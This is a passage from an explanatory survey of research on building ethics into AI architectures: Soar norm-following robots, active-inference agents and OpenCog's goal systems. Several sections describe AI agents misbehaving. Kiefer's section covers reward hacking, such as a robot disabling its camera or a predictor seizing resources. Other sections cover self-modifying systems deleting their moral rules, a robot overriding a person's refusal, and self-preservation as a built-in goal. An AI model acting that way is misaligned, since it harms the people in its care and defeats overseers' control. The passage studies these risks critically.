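where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* finds a cheapest route. Since the patrol ends where it began, the distance to the goal alone would be a poor estimate, and would be zero at the start. Jones and Wray instead used, in essence,

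h = max(n_goal − n_now, d),

where n_goal is the number of border cells the robot must visit, n_now is the number it has visited and d is its distance from the starting point, counted in moves along the grid. A robot that still has to visit ten border cells and is six moves from its starting point needs at least ten more moves.

The norm can be added to this search in two places. In the version Jones and Wray call utilitarian, entering an occupied cell is allowed but adds a penalty to g. In the deontological version, named after ethics based on duties and prohibitions, the search treats entering an occupied cell as an illegal move.

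Suppose one person stands directly in the robot's path. Going around takes four moves and costs 4. Going straight through takes two moves, plus the penalty:

- With a penalty of 1, the direct route costs 2 + 1 = 3, so the robot goes through the person's cell.
- With a penalty of 3, it costs 2 + 3 = 5, so the robot goes around.

The robot begins to avoid people once the penalty exceeds 2, the point at which the two routes score the same. On a full patrol, the threshold also depends on how many people are in the way and which border cells the robot still needs. In Jones and Wray's "consensus" scenario, where the right route is meant to be obvious, the robot avoided people once the penalty was above 4. In their "dilemma" scenario, where avoiding people makes the patrol much longer, the penalty had to be above 8.

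So the penalty is measured in moves. If a designer sets it at 5, the robot stays out of people's space in the easy scenario but walks through it in the dilemma. That may be reasonable for a courtesy, which people also drop when it becomes too inconvenient. But the robot can measure how much a barrel slows it down, and it has no comparable way to measure how much a person minds the intrusion. Jones and Wray acknowledged this difficulty and suggested that an agent might treat a norm as a prohibition by default when it doesn't know how serious breaking it would be.

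The prohibition doesn't need a numerical penalty for violations, but it can make the task impossible. In the dilemma scenario, the route that avoids everyone takes 30 moves. When the robot had to finish in fewer, it found no permitted plan and stayed where it was, which complied with the norm but left the warehouse unpatrolled.

Jones and Wray responded by adding metacognition, which here means extra rules that inspect the agent's plan or its failure to find one. If the prohibition leaves no workable plan, the agent relaxes it just enough to allow one more encounter with a person, and searches again. The version with a penalty instead checks whether its plan enters an occupied cell, its penalty is 4 or less, and it has moves to spare. If all three hold, it raises the penalty to 5 and plans again, adopting the new route if that still completes the patrol.

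The results below come from Jones and Wray. In the dilemma rows, the limit on moves is too low for the long detour, so even a penalty of 9 doesn't keep the robot away from people. "Decisions" is the number of Soar decision cycles the agent used.

| Scenario | Treatment of the norm | Decisions | Avoided people | Completed patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Prohibition | 5,055 | Yes | Yes |
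| Consensus | Penalty of 2 | 587 | No | Yes |
| Consensus | Penalty of 9 | 5,915 | Yes | Yes |
| Consensus | Penalty of 2, with metacognition | 6,928 | Yes | Yes |
| Dilemma | Prohibition | 3,639 | Yes, by not moving | No |
| Dilemma | Penalty of 5 | 1,448 | No | Yes |
| Dilemma | Penalty of 9 | 14,654 | No | Yes |
| Dilemma | Prohibition, with metacognition | 3,913 | No | Yes |

The framing of a norm affects how much computation the robot needs as well as where it goes. In the easy scenario, the penalty of 9 and the prohibition both kept the robot away from people, but the penalty took 17% more decisions because the search still evaluated routes through occupied cells. In the dilemma, the penalty of 9 took nearly four times as many decisions as the prohibition with metacognition, and the robot passed through somebody's space in both cases. These differences are a practical reason to prefer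 one framing over another for a robot that has to act in real time.

The study therefore shows that "avoid entering occupied cells" is not yet a complete instruction, because two reasonable ways of encoding it lead to different behaviour and different kinds of failure. A description of an architecture could not have established this. Jones and Wray kept the architecture and the search method fixed and changed only how the norm entered the search, so the comparison is close to a content swap. The rows with and without metacognition also serve as a small ablation. Without the extra rules, the robot either intrudes needlessly or gives up.

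The same design counts against the claim that Soar makes an agent ethical, because the moral differences came from what the designers put in. They chose the penalties and assumed that the patrol was critical and the courtesy was not, which is why the agent relaxes the norm and keeps the deadline. That priority is sensible for personal space, but the designers would have to reverse it for a norm against running people over. Even the metacognitive check relies on the figure of 4, which was the threshold in this easy scenario and could be wrong for another room.

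Jones and Wray also didn't compare the agent with a baseline outside Soar. Any correct A* program with the same map, costs and limits would find a route with the same total cost, so the routes can't show an advantage for the architecture. Soar might have shown an advantage in learning, because it can turn the results of planning into new rules and avoid planning from scratch next time. But this agent reasoned about individual grid cells, and Jones and Wray found that it didn't transfer what it had learned to similar situations. They also had not yet compared its routes with the ones people would choose.

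### Ships, sailors and pirates

In its next major paper on the subject, the group moved away from building such agents. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, asked what knowledge an agent would need to handle a conflict that nobody had prepared it for. They explored this with Python simulations of an autonomous naval ship.

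In one scenario, the ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated cases, using policies that put different weights on rescuing the sailor and getting home. A well-tuned policy gave a good balance of rescues and safe returns, but in some cases the ship spotted the sailor and then turned for home. Most people would consider rescue a duty once the sailor has been seen. A policy that gave up the search when fuel ran low, but never abandoned a sailor it had seen, produced nearly the same numbers of rescues and safe returns.

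Two policies can score almost equally on rescues and returns even when only one of them leaves a person in the water in plain view, so these measures can miss an important difference. Jones and colleagues concluded that the agent's preferences must be sensitive to such details, because the same duty carries a different weight once the sailor comes into sight.

In another scenario, pirates attack four merchant ships at once and the naval ship can reach only one in time. The duty to intervene applies equally to all four, so ranking duties by importance doesn't help. The agent does better if it treats the duty as a quantity and multiplies the ransom at stake for each ship by the chance of arriving in time. Over 1,000 runs, this strategy avoided more ransom on average than going to the nearest ship or to the most valuable one. The comparison favours this strategy, though, because it measures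 what the strategy tries to maximise. It doesn't show that ransom is the right thing to count, and counting ransom could leave the crew of a less valuable ship without help.

Jones and colleagues then supposed that a memo from command reports that some merchant ships have new water cannons. An agent that ignored the memo wasted its help on ships that could defend themselves. An agent that believed every report would risk withholding help from ships that needed it, so an agent also needs to judge whether a report comes from command or from a stranger on social media.

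They derived seven kinds of knowledge from these cases, including knowledge of how people interpret a constraint, which actions are possible, how reliable a piece of information is and what type of conflict the agent faces. They argued that all seven are necessary but did not claim that they are sufficient. They did not study what people would decide in the scenarios. They assumed the cases were simple enough that the information was clearly relevant, which is plausible for the sailor in the water but less so for the ransoms.

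The requirements are meant to apply to any agent, whether it uses symbols, as Soar mostly does, or a neural network. Laird's own group describes good conduct in a conflict largely in terms of what the agent knows and can do with that knowledge, and leaves the choice of architecture open. The group comes closest to an architectural claim when it hypothesizes that agents will need metacognition while running, so that they can reconsider how they have framed a problem, for instance by treating a duty as a cost or a cost as a duty. An experimenter could test this by giving two agents the same seven kinds of knowledge and letting only one of them reframe the problem. The 2026 entries in Soar's *Publications* include the conference version of the paper and a more general proposal about metacognition, but no title refers to such a test.

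## Does active inference make an agent ethical or safe?

The Soar researchers wrote norms for particular agents and observed what the agents did. Other researchers base their proposals on active inference, a mathematical theory of how any agent perceives and acts. They argue that caution, cooperation or care can arise from it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed the theory since the mid-2000s. Researchers have used it to model human choices, psychiatric illness and neural activity, and more recently to build robots and game-playing programs.

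### The free energy principle

Active inference rests on the free energy principle, which concerns anything that lasts. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that a thing needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a changing world, the boundary survives only if conditions there stay predictable and under control. Friston and colleagues describe such a thing as having a generative model, a statistical account of how the outside world causes what the thing senses. As long as the thing persists, it will mostly sense what the model makes probable. For instance, a healthy person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37 °C, and the person puts on a coat when the cold could lower it.

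Variational free energy measures how poorly a model accounts for an observation. More exactly, it is an upper bound on surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the observation's probability under the model. It also equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is how much the agent has to change its beliefs, and accuracy is how well its new beliefs explain what it sensed. Suppose the care robot thinks the man is asleep and then hears a thud from the bedroom. The belief that he has fallen explains the thud well but requires a large change in the robot's beliefs. The belief that a book slid off his bed may require a smaller change and explain the thud almost as well.

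According to the free energy principle, one can describe any system that persists as keeping its free energy low. Active inference applies this to agents. An agent can lower its free energy by perceiving, which changes its beliefs to fit the world, or by acting, which changes the world to fit its beliefs. The agent's goals are prior beliefs about what it will observe. If a designer gives a care robot a strong prior belief that it will see its patient safe, the robot acts to make that belief come true. A "preference" in this theory is a prior probability and need not involve any feeling.

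### How an active-inference agent chooses

An agent that plans has to compare courses of action before it knows their results. In active inference it calculates the expected free energy of each one and takes the one with the lowest value. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, gives a common form of the calculation, which combines a preference term and an information term:

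G(π) = −E_Q[ln P(o | C)] − E_Q[D_KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

- G(π) is the expected free energy of π, a policy, which means a course of action.
- o is an observation the agent might make, and s is a state of the world that it cannot see directly.
- P(o | C) is the preference distribution, the probability that the agent's preferences C give to each observation.
- Q stands for the agent's own predictions. Q(s | π) is what it expects about the state if it follows the policy, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe after also observing o.
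- E_Q means the average over everything the agent predicts might happen, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The preference term is high when the agent expects to observe things that its preferences make improbable. The information term measures how much the agent expects to learn, and it is subtracted, so informative policies have a lower total. An agent might therefore switch on a light before crossing a dark room, even if nobody gave it a preference for light.

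Suppose the man with the heart condition has slid to the floor, and the care robot can help him or ignore him. Helping leaves him safe with probability 0.9, and ignoring him with probability 0.2. Assume that the robot would learn equally much either way, so that only the preference term matters. If the preference distribution gives "safe" a probability of 0.8 and "harmed" 0.2, the costs are:

- Helping: −(0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.36
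- Ignoring: −(0.2 × ln 0.8 + 0.8 × ln 0.2) ≈ 1.33

The robot helps. If the designer instead gives "safe" a probability of 0.2 and "harmed" 0.8, helping scores about 1.47 and ignoring him about 0.50. The robot chooses the lower score and leaves him on the floor. Its beliefs about what helping achieves haven't changed, and it still applies the formula correctly. The formula works equally well with either preference, so the moral content lies in the preference distribution.

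The information term doesn't protect the man either. If the preference for "safe" is only 0.6, the two policies' scores differ by about 0.28. The robot would then leave him on the floor if watching him gave it 0.3 units more information than helping him would. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides about 0.69 units, so an observation less than half as informative would be enough.

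A subtler problem is that the preference distribution works as a target, not just a ranking. Suppose the robot can see exactly whether the man is safe, and nothing else is uncertain. It then learns more from a policy whose result is hard to predict. With a preference of 0.8 for "safe", a policy that leaves him safe 80% of the time has an expected free energy of 0, while one that leaves him safe 99% of the time has 0.18. The robot prefers the lower value, so it would choose the more dangerous policy because it matches the target. A designer who knows about this problem can prevent it by setting the preference very close to 1.

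### Adding other people's free energy

Designers of ethical agents therefore have to explain where good preferences would come from. One answer is to make the agent minimise free energy for everyone affected. Lerma and Peñaloza (2025), in *NAEL*, propose a "non-anthropocentric ethical logic" on this basis. They object to copying human moral rules into machines, whose perception and thinking differ from ours, and want ethical behaviour to emerge from an agent's interactions. A NAEL agent would minimise a global quantity,

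G_global = Σ E_Qi[F_i] + F_env,

where F_i is the free energy of agent i, Q_i is that agent's beliefs, and F_env stands for uncertainty about the environment. The sum runs over all the agents involved.

The design has three layers. In the first, neural networks perceive the situation and predict what will happen. A logical layer then represents obligations and permissions, other agents' points of view, and how certain the agent is of each belief. This layer also excludes actions that break the norms. The last layer picks the remaining action with the lowest global free energy.

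Lerma and Peñaloza illustrate this with an agent that distributes water during a drought in the "Arid Valley", which has two communities and a wildlife sanctuary. One plan gives 70% of the water to the first community, 30% to the second and none to the sanctuary. The other gives each community 40% and the sanctuary 20%. They suggest that the second plan may have the lower global free energy in the long run because it preserves biodiversity. They call the example a simplified simulation but report no survival rates or free energy values for either plan, so it doesn't test the formula.

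The example depends on moral choices that somebody has to supply, including a norm that no community should go more than a day without water and a function that ranks outcomes, for instance by weighing human survival against ecological balance. The agent may also choose a plan that conflicts with short-term obligations if that plan lowers the global total, which is hard to reconcile with a logical layer that excludes violations beforehand. If data about the second community are very uncertain, the agent may reduce that community's ethical priority in proportion, so a village with broken sensors could get less water because nobody knows how much its people need.

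Adding up free energy also assumes that low free energy is good for people. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) make this assumption explicit in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. They define an agent's well-being as ln P(d), where P(d) is the probability that the agent's model of the world assigns to the data d it has received, and they define harm as the negative of this. They call the definition fairly established in the active inference literature, and note that equations based on it can reproduce the behaviour of animal groups under harm. The definition works only if a person's model describes how things should be as well as how they usually are. A lonely man who has stopped expecting visitors would be surprised if his daughter came to see him. For her visit to count as good for him, his model must still make visits probable in some deeper sense, and an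 outside observer has to work out which of his expectations are also wishes.

Da Costa and colleagues use the definition to sketch Asimov's First Law, the one against harming people. They imagine a robot with theory of mind whose only preferences concern another agent's harm, h. It would choose the action a that minimises

D_KL[P(h | a, d) ‖ P(h | d)] + E[−ln P(o | h, d)].

The first part compares the harm the robot predicts with a preferred distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as harm increases. The second part is ambiguity, or how little the robot would learn about the harm from its observations, which gives it a reason to ask people how they are. The robot would then learn to obey people, because disobeying them surprises them and so counts as harm. It would also learn to protect itself, because a broken robot can't help anyone. Da Costa and colleagues thus derive the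 Second and Third Laws informally from the First.

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge the uncomfortable consequence that the robot would do what it predicts will make a person better off, even against that person's explicit orders. In the case of the refused heart tablet, it might give the man his tablet anyway. They respond that such robots should have limited power to intervene until they understand people's interests better than people do themselves. But on this view the man's refusal matters only as evidence about his well-being, whereas many people think he has a right to refuse even when he is wrong about what is good for him.

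Da Costa and colleagues call their section on alignment "necessarily conceptual" because it requires agents that can learn the structure of someone else's model of the world, and no such agents existed when they wrote it. They also assume the preferred distribution of harm. If several people are involved, a designer must decide how to weigh the harms to each, which they call a complex ethical and societal question outside the scope of their paper. They point to a working program, AXIOM, which uses related principles to master arcade games within 10,000 steps. This is evidence that such agents can learn efficiently, but not that they would treat people well.

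### Shared models and readable preferences

Friston and colleagues are more interested in groups of agents. In a paper from the VERSES AI Research Lab, they envision people and machines forming an "ecosystem" of intelligence over the following decade or more. The agents would share parts of their generative models, and so have a common frame of reference, narratives and goals. Friston and colleagues derive curiosity and belief sharing from the theory, and propose a common modelling language and communication protocol as the first step towards the ecosystem.

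Agents can share preferences without those preferences being good. A defender could argue that shared models would also constrain preferences, since an agent that shares its group's model has little reason to work against the group. Da Costa and colleagues cite simulations in which populations come to share one model and one set of preferences, possibly only over evolutionary time, but add that researchers still need to extend these studies to agents that represent others' minds or learn their own preferences. Even if convergence is reliable, care home robots that all give "safe" a probability of 0.2 will agree with one another and all ignore the man on the floor. If the robots instead shared a model with people, they would take on people's values, along with any neglect or prejudice that the group takes for granted.

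The need to survive may also constrain an agent's preferences, but only those that affect its own survival. An animal that preferred a body temperature of 60 °C would soon die. But a robot can ignore people on the floor and still keep its battery charged and its motors in good repair for years.

Wen makes a more practical argument for safety. Researchers have to infer many AI systems' goals from behaviour, but an active-inference agent stores its beliefs and preferences separately, so an overseer can inspect them. In the worked example, an engineer who saw the value 0.2 next to "safe" could correct it before anyone got hurt. Wen concedes that this advantage fades in complex environments, where tables of numerical preferences are no more transparent than a neural network's weights.

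Wen's solution is to have a large language model write everything in ordinary language. Each agent would keep sentences describing what it expects to observe, how actions change the world, what it prefers and what it initially believes. The agents would form a hierarchy with human values at the top, and each level would pass preferences down to the next. Wen expects errors to stay within one level unless a higher level approves them. Wen also proposes putting unchangeable safety constraints into the agents' prompts.

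The main difficulty is that a preference or constraint stated in words may not control what the agent does. A language model may write "I prefer the patient to be safe" and then choose an action for other reasons, or ignore a constraint in its prompt. Wen makes the same objection to Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, and warns that such models may learn to produce safe-sounding responses that have little to do with their behaviour. Wen argues that active inference offers stronger theoretical guarantees, but those apply to an agent that actually minimises free energy, and a language model that writes about free energy may not be doing so.

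Wen describes the framework as conceptual and its predictions as hypothetical. Wen planned to test the agents on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. High scores on the puzzles would show that the agents reason well, but not that they are safe. Wen also proposed measuring how well the agents respond to correction, whether they keep to their original constraints and how readable their reasoning is, which would bear on safety. No results from these experiments seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

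### A test of the empathy reply

Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that empathy alone doesn't guarantee benevolence, because a manipulator also benefits from knowing what other people think. A later simulation separated the ability to predict others from concern for them. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each choosing to cooperate or defect in every round. Each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing.

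Every agent predicted its partner's next move and scored its own options by

G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ G_other,

where G_self and G_other are the expected payoffs to the agent and its partner with the sign reversed. The empathy parameter λ is the weight on the partner's payoff. An agent with λ = 0 considers only its own points, and one with λ = 1 considers only its partner's.

Under the formula, cooperating in a single round scores better than defecting when λ is greater than (1 + q)/5, where q is the probability the agent assigns to its partner cooperating. An agent that is certain its partner will cooperate therefore needs a λ above 0.4. With λ = 0.3, its weighted score is 3 for cooperating and 3.5 for defecting, so it exploits its partner even though it predicts the partner's choice perfectly. At λ = 0, defecting always scores better, no matter how good the agent's predictions are.

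Albarracin and colleagues found the same pattern over many rounds. Agents that learned about their partners but had λ = 0 cooperated no more than agents without such learning. When both partners had a high enough λ, cooperation lasted. When their λ values were far apart, the agent with the lower λ systematically exploited the other. This happens because, under the single-round formula, any agent with λ above 0.4 cooperates even with a partner that is certain to defect.

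This is the best experimental evidence on the empathy reply, and it counts against the idea that understanding others is enough. Concern for others has to be added separately, and in this study the researchers set it by hand. They also examined negative weights on the partner's payoff, which represent spite, so the same design can produce an agent that values its partner's losses.

Planning further ahead slightly reduced cooperation when the agent expected little reciprocity, but greatly increased it against a partner that copied the agent's last move. An architecture can therefore help an agent act on its concern, or find that cooperation benefits it. However, the part of the program that chose actions used the game's payoffs directly instead of the preference distribution of standard active inference. Any program that weighed the payoffs in the same way would have the same thresholds.

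Albarracin and colleagues also describe an earlier system by Matsumura and colleagues, in which robots account for other agents' expected free energy when moving around them. The system is meant to improve coordination and safety margins, and it shows that a designer can build this kind of consideration into a robot's movements. But a robot that leaves people enough room in a corridor may still be useless when someone refuses their medicine.

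### Prompts in place of an architecture

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) make one of the most explicit proposals for built-in ethics. They want to build an intrinsic morality into an AI's cognitive architecture and world model, based on four Buddhist principles. Mindfulness means continuously monitoring one's own thinking, and emptiness means not holding beliefs and goals rigidly. Non-duality means dropping the strict boundary between self and others, and boundless care means concern for the flourishing of all beings.

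Laukkonen and colleagues suggest how active inference could implement these ideas. For emptiness, they raise the agent's prior probabilities to a power α, and a lower α makes the agent less committed to them. Goals are priors in active inference, so lowering α weakens good goals as well as bad ones. For the care robot, whose preference for "safe" is 0.8, an α of 0.5 halves the difference in score between helping and ignoring, from 0.97 to 0.49. Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that emptiness and non-duality may not produce benevolence, and they rely on boundless care for that. They propose implementing it by giving extra weight to signals of other beings' distress. But a torturer also pays close attention to distress, so the agent still needs a preference for relieving it.

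Their pilot experiment did not use active inference. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, 100 potentially harmful requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The model answered each request without added instructions and then under six kinds of contemplative instruction. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 59.4 with no added instruction to 74.7 with all four principles combined, a large effect of 0.96 standard deviations. The average was 71.6 with the instruction about boundless care alone. It was 64.7 with the instruction about emptiness alone, but that increase was not statistically significant.

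The grading favoured the contemplative answers because depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and the instructions asked for much the same qualities. A gain of 38 points on those three criteria would account for the entire improvement, even if the answers were no less harmful. In one example, a student asks for help cheating on a test, and neither answer gives it. The standard answer is a one-sentence refusal, while the boundless-care answer also sympathises and suggests ways to study, which makes it more helpful.

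The experiment also lacked a control instruction of similar length, such as a request to think carefully about possible harms. Without one, nobody can tell whether the Buddhist content mattered or whether any prompt to reflect would have worked as well. Most importantly, the architecture was the same in every condition. Laukkonen and colleagues call this kind of prompting "extrinsic" and leave intrinsic methods for future work. They did not build an agent with the proposed free-energy terms, so their result is evidence only that instructions can change how a language model answers.

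### Does software have the right kind of motivation?

Alex Kiefer, who co-wrote the "ecosystems" paper, doubts that a digital program can be deeply aligned, even if it uses the mathematics of free energy. In *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), Kiefer asks what would justify confidence that a machine values anything, beyond behaving as if it did. Kiefer argues that living things act from their own internal fluctuations, which their structure channels into coherent behaviour, much as a stack of logs channels a fire. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations because they would corrupt its code. On this view, real motivation requires hardware whose physical processes directly carry out the thinking, so the mind cannot survive the loss of that hardware.

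If Kiefer is right, ordinary software versions of NAEL or of Wen's agents could at best imitate care. Kiefer's case is philosophical, and Kiefer reports no experiments. Kiefer admits that such a broad notion of what counts as alive "seems to rule nothing out", since every physical system, including a computer, has small fluctuations, but responds that today's AI systems have no coherent agent at the scale where people attribute intelligence to them.

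Kiefer also holds that we should expect reward hacking from systems that lack real motivation, meaning that they will score well in ways their designers did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera to avoid seeing any mess. But a badly chosen goal is enough to explain this, and living creatures take similar shortcuts, as drug addiction shows. Real motives also need not be good ones. Kiefer accepts that machines with real motives might be self-interested, but thinks it only makes sense to instill values in something that can value.

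Kiefer and Wen disagree about reward hacking. Wen contrasts active inference with systems that maximise a reward and so can learn to hack it. Kiefer imagines a powerful predictor that takes over resources so that it receives only easily predictable inputs, and adds in a footnote, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'."

The care robot's preferences concern what it observes. Suppose it could point its camera at a photograph of the man sitting safely in his chair and count that as seeing him safe. On preferences alone, the photograph would score 0.22 and helping him would score 0.36, where lower is better. The information term could still lead the robot to help, because an old photograph would teach it nothing. It would choose to help if it expected to learn more than 0.14 units by doing so. A designer can also define preferences over the state of the world instead of over observations,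 as Da Costa and colleagues do in their main formula. Both safeguards work only if the robot's model correctly represents the photograph as a photograph.

### Why data can refute a model but not the principle

Da Costa and colleagues call the theory's starting point a tautology. The more probable a system's behaviour is, the more evidence that behaviour provides for a model that describes the system. This is true of a kind nurse, a cruel nurse and, as Friston and colleagues accept, a rock. If the care robot regularly ignores people on the floor, ignoring them is its probable behaviour, and the description still fits. Mathematicians can look for errors in the derivations or show that a system doesn't meet their assumptions. But no observation of an agent's behaviour can refute the general principle, and for the same reason nobody can use the principle to predict that an agent will behave well.

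A process theory is more specific because it states how a particular brain or machine carries out active inference, including which states it represents, what it prefers and how it uses expected free energy to make choices. Researchers can test such a theory. Da Costa and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Friston and others, *Active Inference: A Process Theory*, and a 2023 experiment by Isomura, Kotani and Friston on networks of neurons grown in vitro. Such an experiment can show that a proposed model of those neurons is wrong, but it cannot refute the general mathematics.

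The same is possible for the care robot. In one version of the theory, an agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e^(−G). With the preference of 0.8 for "safe" and equal information gain, the robot would help the man in about 73% of cases and ignore him in the rest. If it helped in 95 out of 100 trials, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong. The test works only if the researchers fix the preferences before they see the robot's choices. Otherwise they can adjust the preferences to fit almost any result.

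*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on assessing agency in AI systems, attributes unexpected behaviour to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or incorrect assumptions in the model, and never to the decision mechanism, which always minimises expected free energy. This can help to find a fault in a machine whose code can be inspected. But if bad behaviour is never evidence against the mechanism, good behaviour can't be evidence for it. To show that the mechanism is responsible for good behaviour, a designer would need to compare the agent with a baseline that has the same preferences. In the Arid Valley, for example, Lerma and Peñaloza could publish NAEL's norms and preferences in advance, simulate a drought and compare the results with those of a simple planner that follows the same norms and ranks outcomes in the same way.

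## What have the OpenCog designs promised, and what has been built?

OpenCog's designers, like researchers in active inference, want an agent to keep an explicit record of its goals, but they expect general intelligence to need many methods of reasoning and learning. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, leads the OpenCog Foundation. In 2008 his team released large parts of an earlier system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, as the open-source OpenCog. The project aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Since 2002, Goertzel has published plans for making such a machine ethical, so readers can compare those plans with what the project built.

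### A shared store of knowledge

An OpenCog system keeps its knowledge in the AtomSpace, a network of nodes and links. A link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links, so the system can represent a statement about another statement. In the care robot, one link might record that the man refused his heart tablet, and another that the nurse doubts he understood the question. Several programs work on this network:

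- Probabilistic logic estimates how likely a conclusion is.
- Evolutionary learning tries out small programs and builds new ones from the best.
- Attention allocation gives priority to the knowledge that matters most at the moment.
- Pattern mining looks for regularities.

The designers hope that when one method can't solve a problem, another can take over, which they call cognitive synergy. For instance, if the robot can't work out by logic why the man refuses, it might find through pattern mining that he refuses only on days when he has missed lunch.

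Top-level goals direct much of this work, as Goertzel explained in a 2015 article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Programmers supply the first goals. The system then looks for actions that would probably achieve them in its current situation, and works out subgoals that might help. As a first approximation, Goertzel suggested eight goals: joy, growth and choice throughout the universe, the continuity of patterns over time, novelty in the system's own experience, human fulfilment, people's satisfaction with the system, and self-preservation.

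Each system would give these goals its own weights, which can determine how it answers a moral question. In an example with invented numbers and an invented adding rule, the care robot estimates that accepting the man's refusal has a 0.9 chance of satisfying the goal of choice and a 0.5 chance of satisfying the goal of fulfilment. For repeated reminders, the chances are 0.4 and 0.8. If the robot adds the chances, accepting scores 1.4 and reminding scores 1.2, so it accepts the refusal. If fulfilment counts double, accepting scores 1.9 and reminding scores 2.0, so it keeps reminding him. Goertzel acknowledged that the list of goals was somewhat arbitrary and closely matched his own values, and that other weights would produce systems with different politics. The goals and their weights are therefore moral content, which a designer can change without changing the AtomSpace or the reasoning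 methods.

A system also has to turn a goal such as human fulfilment into something it can estimate. Goertzel warned that the system would then pursue its estimate, and that if the estimate was bad, it could wrongly conclude that it was succeeding. A care robot that judged fulfilment by smiles might learn that the man smiles whenever it takes the tablet away. Goertzel hoped that a system would learn better estimates by spending time and doing things with people.

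### What Hyperon changes

Around 2020 the developers decided that OpenCog was too slow and too hard to use, and began to rebuild it almost from scratch. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe the result in *OpenCog Hyperon*. Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and the general theory of mind behind it, but its designers want it to run across many machines without a central owner. It also has its own programming language, MeTTa.

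A MeTTa program is part of the AtomSpace. For example, a programmer can store the rule "(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))". Given a query about Socrates, the system fills in the variable and concludes that he is mortal. Because the rule is an ordinary entry in the AtomSpace, another program can find and rewrite it. A rule that a competent adult may refuse treatment would work the same way, so an engineer could easily inspect and correct it, but the system could also remove it.

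### Wired values and taught values

Long before Hyperon, Goertzel (2002) argued in an essay on AI morality that a system able to modify itself might delete the moral rules its programmers had given it, or reinterpret the words in them. He proposed a hierarchy with the most abstract values at the top, because he expected those to survive repeated self-modification best. He rejected a plan by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI safety, to put friendliness to humans at the top, because he thought that value was too specific, and unnatural for a mind very different from ours.

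Novamente's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of a component called the PleasureNode. Programmers wired the node to respond to values they could define mathematically, such as creating new patterns, knowing a wide variety of them, and preserving old ones that had proved useful. They couldn't do this for life or happiness, because the system had no way to recognise a living thing or a happy person. Goertzel expected teachers to instil those values by raising the node's satisfaction whenever the system was around happy people.

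This arrangement best protects the values that help the man with the heart tablet least. A robot that likes new patterns might find his symptoms interesting, but its concern for him would have to come from teaching, and Goertzel gave the taught values only "at least a prayer of survival" once a system began to rewrite itself. Novamente also lacked the sight and hearing it needed to read people's emotions, and the team had put off that work for at least a couple of years. Goertzel repeatedly called his ideas speculative and expected to learn more from experiments with moderately intelligent systems.

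### Nine ways to improve the odds

Ten years later, *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) extended the plan to an agent's upbringing and the society around it. Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could guarantee that an advanced AGI would act for human benefit, so they looked for ways to make this more likely.

| Proposal | Where it applies | What it needs |
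|---|---|---|
| Build in the capacity to acquire and combine several kinds of ethical knowledge | The agent | Several types of memory |
| Teach ethics through rich interaction, in stages | Upbringing | Any system that learns from people |
| Give it a stable hierarchy of goals | The agent | Explicit goals that guide much of its activity |
| Keep early self-improvement slow and involve people in it | Upbringing | A system that modifies itself and is motivated to consult others |
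| Connect it closely to the "Global Brain" of people, computers and the internet | Upbringing | Internet access and many human teachers |
| Help people with opposing views to reach a consensus | The wider world | No particular AI system |
| Create a community of AGIs that support and correct one another | The wider world | AGIs of similar power, preferably able to read one another's knowledge |
| Advance AGI software and ethical theory together | The wider world | Cooperation between researchers |
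| Develop advanced AGI sooner | The wider world | Money and effort |

Only the capacity for ethical knowledge and the hierarchy of goals are mainly features of an agent. For ethical knowledge, Goertzel and Pitt matched six types of memory to six aspects of moral judgement. Episodic memory would let the care robot compare tonight's refusal with earlier ones. Sensorimotor memory would let it mirror the man's distress, and declarative memory would let it reason from principles. Procedural memory would supply good habits, such as lowering its voice. Attentional memory would direct it to what matters morally, and intentional memory would help it question its goals, including whether getting the man to take his tablet justifies a lie.

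Goertzel and Pitt argued that a mature mind needs a balance of all six. Their account of what a moral agent has to be able to do is plausible, but it doesn't specify what the robot should do when its habits favour reminding the man again and its principles favour leaving him alone. Soar also has memories for facts, past events and skills, so a Soar programmer could apply much of the same scheme.

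The closest Goertzel and Pitt came to a claim about OpenCog's own machinery concerns attention. OpenCog learns which pieces of knowledge tend to be useful together, and these habits of attention fade slowly. The two suggested that if a system first learned to behave ethically, its habits might help it resist having them replaced by unethical ones. By the same reasoning, a system with a bad first teacher would resist improvement.

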